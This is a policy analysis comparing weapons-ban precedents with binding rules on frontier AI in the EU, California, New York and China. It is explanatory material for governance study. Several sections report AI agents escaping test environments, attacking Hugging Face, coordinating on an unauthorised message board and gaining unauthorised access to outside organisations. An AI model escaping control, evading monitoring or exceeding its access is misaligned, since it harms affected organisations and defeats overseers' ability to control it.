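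The chemical convention, by contrast, requires each party to declare its weapons and former weapons factories. Inspectors from the OPCW check the declarations, watch the destruction round the clock and visit civilian chemical plants. By 2010 they had carried out more than 4,000 inspections, covering 195 weapons-related sites and more than 1,100 industrial ones, Walker reports. A party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Countries that stay out are at a disadvantage, because members may trade the chemicals on the two strictest schedules only with each other, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

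Destruction was slow and expensive. Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of 2012, and Walker put the eventual American bill at about $40 billion. The United States destroyed the last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023).

That figure covers only what governments declared. Albania joined in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003, after a new government had surveyed its military sites. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Inspectors did not prevent that attack, but they could examine the evidence and name those responsible. Nobody managed to do this for Sverdlovsk in time to make a difference.

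### Blinding lasers

States banned the use of gas when it was already a familiar weapon. In October 1995, the parties to the CCW, the convention behind the autonomous weapons talks, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon before its first use in battle.

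Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, recounts that most governments at first regarded blinding laser weapons as science fiction. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a rule on them in 1986, but other governments were indifferent. Two products changed this in 1995. A Chinese company offered a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised in a leaflet that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system that could blind people a kilometre away. The United States still opposed a protocol in January, but it reversed its position three weeks before the conference, after a report by Human Rights Watch, letters from members of Congress and an internal Pentagon review.

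The protocol prohibits using the weapons and transferring them to anyone, but not developing or producing them. Ten states wanted a ban on production, but four objected that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

Drafters also had to protect the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, so the ban covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. France took this to mean that blinding had to be a weapon's only purpose, which would have let a manufacturer avoid the ban by adding a second function. The final text also covers weapons for which blinding is one of several combat functions. Accidental blinding by an ordinary laser is not a breach, though armies must take precautions against it.

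The case supports banning a weapon early, before armies rely on it. But the parties gave up little. They kept every laser they were already using, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the banned ones had limited military use.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Chemicals and AI models raise the same difficulty, because harmful and useful ones can be physically identical. The conventions show that drafters can deal with this without listing every dangerous item, and that rival powers will sometimes admit foreign inspectors to secret military sites. They also show that a ban on use can later be extended to possession, but the first such extension took 47 years, so a similar progression in AI could also be slow.

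The general-purpose criterion fits AI less well than it seems to, because it depends partly on quantity. Three hundred tonnes of chlorine at a small waterworks looks suspicious, but the number of copies of an AI model can't distinguish a hospital drafting letters from a criminal writing malicious software, since each needs only one. Computing power is a better measure because running thousands of copies takes many chips, but a large AI company has lawful reasons to own as many chips as it can afford.

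A test of purpose would also fail to cover the behaviour that most worried the Beijing scientists. Unlike nerve agents, which can only leak, AI agents can try to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 were there for research, which any version of the criterion would permit.

Destroying a banned model would be harder to verify than destroying a chemical weapon. Inspectors can watch a shell burn and know that the sarin in it is gone, but a developer could delete a model's weights in front of them and keep a copy on another drive. If the developer had already published the weights for download, thousands of other people would have copies too. Inspectors would also have no list to check against, because governments have never declared their holdings of models as they declared their chemical stocks.

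Germs resemble AI models more than chemicals do, because a vial of bacteria can grow into a large batch within days and the equipment for making a weapon may be the same as the equipment for making a vaccine. The comparison is discouraging, since the biological convention, unlike the chemical one, has no inspections, and a founding party violated it on an enormous scale.

The greatest difference between these bans and a red line on frontier systems is what states would give up. Nixon gave up weapons he did not expect to need, and the criterion left the chemical and pharmaceutical industries free to continue their lawful work. A limit on the training or abilities of frontier systems would restrict lawful work itself. Countries without leading AI companies might also repeat the objection raised in 1925 that restrictions on supply would make the existing leaders' advantage permanent.

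A treaty modelled on these conventions could plausibly ban a model that a government had trained specifically to design pathogens. It would be much less effective against a general-purpose model that had learned the same skill along with thousands of others, because the model's owner could cite a lawful purpose for nearly all of those skills.

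## What governments have required of frontier models

The European Union, California, New York and China have adopted binding rules that cover general-purpose AI models, but these rules mostly require developers to publish information or follow a procedure. Governments have not tried to ban these models as they banned nerve agents. In 2024, the companies themselves made the clearest promise to stop building a model that is too dangerous.

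### The Seoul promise

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge had no legal force, and each company chose its own thresholds.

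By late 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, though not all of them had signed in Seoul. But some companies have weakened the promise to stop. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

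That argument has some merit, but a threshold is not a red line if a company may cross it because a competitor has. The argument is also a good reason for a rule that covers every company at once.

Anthropic later chose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and Anthropic wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. No law required the delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

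### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the uses it forbids in Article 5. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or individual calculations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, they would reach that number in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is. Crossing the threshold is legal, but it brings four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's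 *Article 55* reproduces:

- The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
- It must report serious incidents without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Models that anyone can download have to meet these duties too. The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes one way to decide. Providers can also show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

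The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the main text. Each signatory divides systemic risks into tiers and defines which level it considers acceptable. It must consider cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing a model, it carries out a full risk assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It also commits to deciding on this basis whether to go on developing, releasing or using the model.

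This is a more detailed version of the Seoul promise, and this time a regulator reads the results, but the company still writes the criteria. The developer of the imagined model that can copy itself would have to test that ability and consider whether it could lead to a loss of control. It could still rent the model to hospitals if it concluded that its monitoring made the risk acceptable.

The code assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have these duties. It warns that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asks the Commission to update the threshold or add others based on capabilities. A crude threshold does less damage here than in a ban, because a company with a large but harmless model loses time on paperwork but can still sell the model.

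### Can the Commission withdraw a model?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may also ask a provider to reduce risks or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

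A company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The maximum for prohibited practices is 7%, but 3% is enough to make most companies comply.

The Commission can withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the Act does not name any capability that would oblige it to do so. Article 93 allows withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", which leaves room for the Commission and the company to dispute whether a case meets that standard. A company can also propose its own safeguards, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop its developer from selling it elsewhere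 or training a successor, and it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

By early December 2026 the Commission was not known to have restricted or withdrawn any model, or fined any provider, under these rules. It had mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about models with systemic risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives a slightly later date for the requests and reports that more than 30 companies received them.

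The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after AI agents attacked outside organisations in several incidents. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A few days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a slower pace (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), but neither statement changed the law.

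In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that companies report, since the strictest duties depend on those reports.

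The slow start was partly a choice. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fall short. But it also has few staff for the work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had recommended 100. To order a withdrawal that would survive in court, the unit would probably have to show that a leading laboratory had misjudged its own model, which is difficult with so few specialists.

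### Models that escape before release

In July, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) recounts another incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

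Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On one reading, a company therefore has no duties under the Act for such an escape, even if the same escape after release would be a serious incident.

The Commission has good replies. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission also counts a model as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells. The exemption would be a weak defence if the escaped agents ran on a version of a model already on sale, but a much stronger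 one if they ran on an entirely new model that nobody outside the company had used.

If the exemption covers testing, the EU's strongest powers over frontier models start only after the stage when a rule on escape or self-copying would be most useful.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, includes the text as *California SB 53* (2025). The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

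These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The EU's rules may not cover internal use. Staff who report dangers have legal protection.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

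- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This list is close to the red lines the scientists drew in Beijing, but California uses it to decide what companies must assess and publish. SB 53 does not forbid anyone to train or release a model that poses these risks. If a company's tests showed that its new model could help design a pathogen, the company could describe the results and its safeguards and release the model the same day, provided its own framework allowed that.

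If the framework did not allow it, the release would be illegal. Each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework, carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary limit legally binding. But the company can change the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual sales for a company just above the revenue threshold and a trivial amount for the largest laboratories. A company would probably worry more that the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, would prove in public that it had ignored its own safety policy.

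SB 53 contains one clear prohibition, which bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's agents did this when they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate. Although the law was written with loss of control in mind, it may not require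 a company to report a case that harms only computers.

### A prohibition that New York removed

New York's legislature went further at first. As passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways such as through a biological weapon. This was a system-level limit on release, although "unreasonable" left room to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

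Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses roughly the same thresholds as California's. It is stricter in some respects, because it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and places the companies under the oversight of a new office in the state's financial regulator. But like California's law, it will allow a company to release a dangerous model if the company has followed the procedure.

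California had already rejected a similar prohibition in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. His objection is essentially an argument for regulating uses. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 is narrower than earlier proposals, which included a "kill switch" and outside audits.

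In both states, legislators were willing to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but governors were not. Technology companies and investors lobbied hard against both prohibitions. Their best argument was that nobody could know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, particularly for a model that other people can modify. Supporters could answer that makers of cars and medicines already face such standards.

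### Washington and the states

The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considers too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

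An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear intact, although the threat of federal action gave New York another reason to accept a milder version of its law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concern about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That makes a broad federal ban on state rules less likely, at least on the president's terms.

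If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state can also let companies follow those instead.

### China's control over release

China comes closer to requiring permission before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must keep it from producing illegal content, including material that endangers national security or undermines the socialist system. They must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials can delay or refuse a filing, so releasing a chatbot takes far more official involvement for a Chinese laboratory at home than for an American one in California.

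The assessment is mainly about content. Under a technical standard that regulators use, a company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The questions deal largely with politics, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

The measures also do not apply to companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory may therefore train any model and run it internally. As in Europe, an agent that escaped during development might fall outside the rules for models, though hacking is a crime in both places.

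China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and a state cybersecurity centre published in September 2025, warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. It also lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. It recommends leaving final decisions to people and building in emergency controls that can stop a system.

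The framework is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. But Chinese regulators often turn such documents into technical standards and later into conditions for filing. If they did the same for loss of control, China could add a limit on behaviour to its existing approval system.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Disclosure | Process | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk (binding) | Notification and incident reports | Evaluation, risk reduction, security | None set in advance, but the Commission can request withdrawal |
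| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Framework and model reports for the AI Office | Risk tiers and assessment before release | Going ahead when the company itself finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 (binding) | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Compliance with one's own framework | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, since the ban on release was removed |
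| China's 2023 measures (binding) | Filing with the authorities | Security assessment and content tests | Illegal content, and public launch of covered services without filing |
| China's 2025 framework (guidance) | None required | Human control and emergency stops | None |
| Seoul commitments (company pledge) | Published framework | Thresholds and safeguards | Developing or deploying a model above the company's own limit |

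The entries under "prohibition" differ a great deal from the red lines that scientists have proposed. China forbids companies from launching certain services without filing, but they may launch once they complete the procedure. The voluntary code and the Seoul commitments come closer, because they can require a company to stop, but the company decides where the limit is. The EU's power of withdrawal doesn't leave that decision to the company, but it depends on officials finding a problem and then choosing to act. The EU's ban on generators that make non-consensual sexual images and lack adequate safeguards is still the strictest binding rule that restricts the release of general-purpose systems because of what they can produce.

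Disclosure and process requirements are still useful to anyone who wants a stricter rule later. A government cannot enforce a ban on models above some level of skill at cyberattack unless it knows which companies are training large models and has a reliable test for that skill. The EU now receives notifications of very large models, and California receives assessments of unreleased models. If the companies' tests are poor, regulators will have a chance to find out before they base a prohibition on them.

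### Attempts to forbid more

No country is known to prohibit training a model above a set size or developing a general-purpose model with a particular dangerous ability. Several such bans have been proposed, mostly in the United States.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Companies that broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would not necessarily bar the release of a model that did badly in the tests. Congress would decide later what should follow from the results.

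In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres until the country had stronger safeguards. The moratorium would slow frontier training by limiting the supply of computing power, but companies could keep training in their existing centres or move abroad.

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner then proposed a milder bill on 24 September 2026, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. None of the three bills is known to have passed either chamber. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

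In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published the most complete draft of an international ban. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require governments to monitor smaller ones. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and inspected data centres. No government has adopted the draft, which would stop all the leading companies from training new frontier models.

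Governments are discussing much more modest arrangements. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU hopes the change in Congress will make a global agreement easier, according to Uuk. Von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time. Neither plan is known to include a ban on any model, capability or training run.

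## What the cases share and what they show about limits on the systems

The main cases compare as follows on the six points that matter for a precedent:

| Case | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Legal force | Exceptions | How a breach might come to light | What the parties gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | Deciding to use nuclear weapons without human control | Political commitment | None stated | Espionage, or a launch | Nothing known |
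| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Military decisions by AI with no human involved | Spoken, with no published text | Possibly all minor actions | Records of the side that broke it | Little or a lot, depending on the version |
| EU's original eight bans | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Social scoring, harmful manipulation and six other practices | Law with heavy fines | Defence, national security, some police work | Complaints and investigations | Some police use of live facial recognition |
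| EU's 2026 bans on sexual images | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Making the images, or supplying generators that are built for them or lack safeguards | Law with heavy fines | Consent (adults only), defence, national security | Anyone can test a public tool | Very little |
| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | No one yet | Mainly weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Undecided | Undecided | Records of the attacker | Nothing yet |
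| Anthropic's limits on Claude | The Pentagon, as a customer | Autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Contract | None for these two uses | Unclear, since Anthropic could not see military use | Nothing lasting, since the Pentagon rejected the limits |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 states | Developing or possessing the weapons | Treaty | Protective and other peaceful purposes | Accidents and defectors, as there are no inspectors | Weapons of doubtful military value |
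| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nearly every state | Developing, possessing or using the weapons | Treaty | Industry, medicine, protection, police use of tear gas | Declarations and inspections | Huge stocks that cost billions to destroy |
| EU and Californian rules on frontier models | Developers of the largest models | Very little, since they mostly require tests, plans and reports | Law with fines | Possibly models still in testing (EU) | Company reports and, in the EU, regulators' access | Time and some secrecy |

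### What agreement costs

States have mostly accepted bans that required little of them. The Lima statement is the clearest example, since neither president seems to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this pattern least well. The United States and Russia destroyed huge stocks under it at great expense, although both had largely lost interest in the weapons before they signed.

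This explanation can easily become circular, because one can always claim afterwards that whatever a state gave up can't have mattered much to it. To test the explanation fairly, one has to judge beforehand how much it matters to the state, from what the government is planning and spending.

One week in November 2026 comes close to such a test. On Monday the 16th, as delegates gathered in Geneva, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States would probably oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. On Friday, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. A few hours later, the Geneva talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss press report that nearly 100 countries had wanted one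 and that the United States was among those opposed.

Washington endorsed human involvement during a television interview and, in the same week, resisted making it a legal duty. The spoken endorsement left American officials free to decide what "involved" means. But a treaty might not have required the Pentagon to give up any weapon it already had, because the Pentagon's own directive requires human judgement. The Pentagon would mainly have lost the freedom to change its rules later.

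Nobody knows what frontier systems will be able to do in five years, so a government that accepted a limit on them would be giving up options of unknown and possibly enormous value. The test is imperfect, however, because the Trump administration dislikes multilateral rules in general and might have opposed this one even if it had given up nothing by accepting it.

States sometimes accept heavy burdens if they are frightened enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tolerated intrusive inspections because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit on frontier AI would feel a similar fear, but neither Trump nor Xi has publicly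 expressed one.

### Who is exempt

Binding bans often exempt the security services. The EU AI Act is the best example, because it excludes defence and national security and has a long list of exceptions for the police. The two weapons conventions fit this pattern least, because they are binding and apply above all to armed forces.

The difference probably comes from what each law is for. The EU was regulating a market, so it could exempt armies without defeating the law's purpose, whereas a ban on nerve gas that exempted armies would be pointless. When the whole subject is military, a government that wants to keep its freedom to act can't ask for a military exception, so it opposes binding rules instead, as the United States and Russia did in Geneva.

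Frontier systems are both civilian products and military assets. A limit written as market regulation would probably exempt models that armed forces train for themselves. Arms control would cover those models, but only if rivals could check them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone count them. They might also stockpile chips before a ban takes effect.

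An exemption of this kind would do more damage than the one in the AI Act. A police force allowed to scan faces affects the people in front of its cameras, but a military laboratory that trained a model it could not control might endanger people in every country, including countries that had followed the rule.

### Harm that people can see

Rules seem more likely to cover the system itself, and not only its uses, when the harm is visible and people already condemn it. The EU's bans on sexual images fit this pattern best, since the Grok scandal led within a year to a ban that covers the design of general image generators. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the weakest match because states banned the weapon before any army had used it in battle, although they did not ban its production.

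Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They studied the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. They counted 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI:

- 90 concern a use, and about half of these are in binding law.
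- 24 concern a capability, and about a fifth of these are binding, which is roughly five rules.
- 13 concern an outcome.

The prohibitions were most common where lawmakers could build on existing criminal law or online safety law. Only one covered help in making weapons of mass destruction, and none covered the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The survey leaves out military uses, as well as the United States and China, the governments that matter most for frontier systems. But it suggests that the EU is not unusual in starting from familiar harms.

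This would be a serious problem for the worst risks, because a red line on them is supposed to work before anyone sees the harm. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument of researchers at the think tank Chatham House, who expect meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

The escapes of AI agents in July 2026 were a small crisis of that sort. In the next five months, the EU sent formal requests for information and many leaders made speeches, but no government is known to have adopted a new prohibition in response. Perhaps the incidents were too mild to prompt one, since they harmed computers and nobody died. It may also be too early to judge, because even the quick ban on sexual images took longer than five months.

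### Stepping stones or distractions

Many people who accept that the existing bans are weak still value them as a start. Researchers at Fudan University argue that communication becomes more valuable when governments are not ready for broad cooperation. They say the Lima statement was widely seen at the time as a sign that the American–Chinese dialogue on AI could extend to strategic matters.

Their own account also contains a good reply. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments never scheduled the second round of talks they had planned, and the dialogue stalled until May 2026. Neither side withdrew the sentence on nuclear weapons, but that sentence did not keep the talks going.

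A related hope is that voluntary practice will turn into rules. Schwab and colleagues attribute this view to Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises lead to shared assessments, then to common standards, and finally to market expectations that work much like regulation. This has happened in other industries. In frontier AI, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened earlier promises because of competition, so voluntary practice can also become weaker.

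*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a more practical case for small steps, suggesting that checks developed to enforce American export controls could later help to monitor an international agreement. One check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond of the server's request can't be more than about 100 kilometres away.

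Testing such tools early is sensible, whatever happens to the treaty. But the other party to an agreement would have to trust the tools too. The Fudan researchers report that China already worries about tampering and hidden access in chips that must pass through the United States for testing under American rules. A tool one rival built to restrain the other may be a poor basis for a system both must rely on.

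The evidence that existing bans create shared terms is fairly weak. Schwab and colleagues asked whether national prohibitions could supply the raw material for an international agreement on red lines, and concluded that they largely could not. Loss of control appears in four incompatible forms:

- Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously.
- An assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia, covers limits on self-copying and real-time kill switches.
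- Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice commits companies not to proceed if they find a risk unacceptable.

A negotiator could not combine these rules into one, since they have no threshold or trigger in common. Schwab and colleagues still argue that countries can close many gaps with national rules, without waiting for the world to agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

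Anton Leicht thinks that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people deploy AI, because they cannot bind the United States. He sees rules on use as the realistic goal for these countries, not as a step towards anything else. He is probably right about their bargaining power. But a model acquires its dangerous abilities in training and every product built on it inherits them, so a country that regulates only deployment has to hope that the United States and China deal with those abilities.

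Some critics go further and see the talks on uses as a way to avoid action. Løvold quotes Tegmark calling the Geneva result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". The ICRC (2026) also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward". Even if Tegmark is right about autonomous weapons, the talks did not necessarily hold back limits on frontier systems, because there is little sign that the same diplomats would otherwise have been negotiating those limits.

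A better objection is about time. Barnett argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI if they allow anyone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model first. If he is right, a gap like the 47 years between the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention would be far too long. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, so he may overstate the urgency. But the measures he mainly recommends would preserve the option of restraint and impose a fairly small burden today. Governments could take them while continuing to negotiate about uses.

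So far, the bans on use have mostly led to more diplomacy about uses. The Lima statement inspired a UN resolution on nuclear command, and the weapons talks produced a definition of autonomous weapons. No government is known to have used one of the AI bans as a basis for limiting training or capability.

### Washington, Beijing and global governance

The American government rejects the kind of institution that many supporters of red lines want. In September 2025, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. He gave the Council a similar warning a year later.

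The administration does talk to China directly. In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would develop a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The Fudan researchers observe that this turns attention away from what the two states themselves do with AI. Bessent also wanted to build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them worldwide. An agreement on those terms might restrict who can obtain a model, but would not restrict what the model can do.

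China prefers broader forums. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI, testing based on risk and a larger role for the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese officials emphasise equal participation and help for developing countries, and object to exclusive blocs and to countries obstructing others' access to technology.

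These proposals suit China because it is the main target of American chip controls and many developing countries already use its models. They also do not ban any kind of frontier system. China is more willing than the United States to discuss global rules, but neither government has offered to limit its own training.

The American position rules out a powerful central agency, but not necessarily mutual checks. Under the START treaty of 1991, one of the precedents Finke surveys, the United States and the Soviet Union were to inspect each other's nuclear sites without an international agency in charge. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so a limit could in principle begin with just those two, though the Trump administration would have to want one.

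### Checking a use and checking a training run

A forbidden use may look just like a permitted one, particularly inside a military network, and most prohibitions don't address this problem. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 56% don't specify who would notice a breach, and only about eight name a monitor other than the regulated party.

A large training run is easier to observe because it needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and strong cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement and divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones.

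New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors. Three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore follow most new chips from the factory to a data centre.

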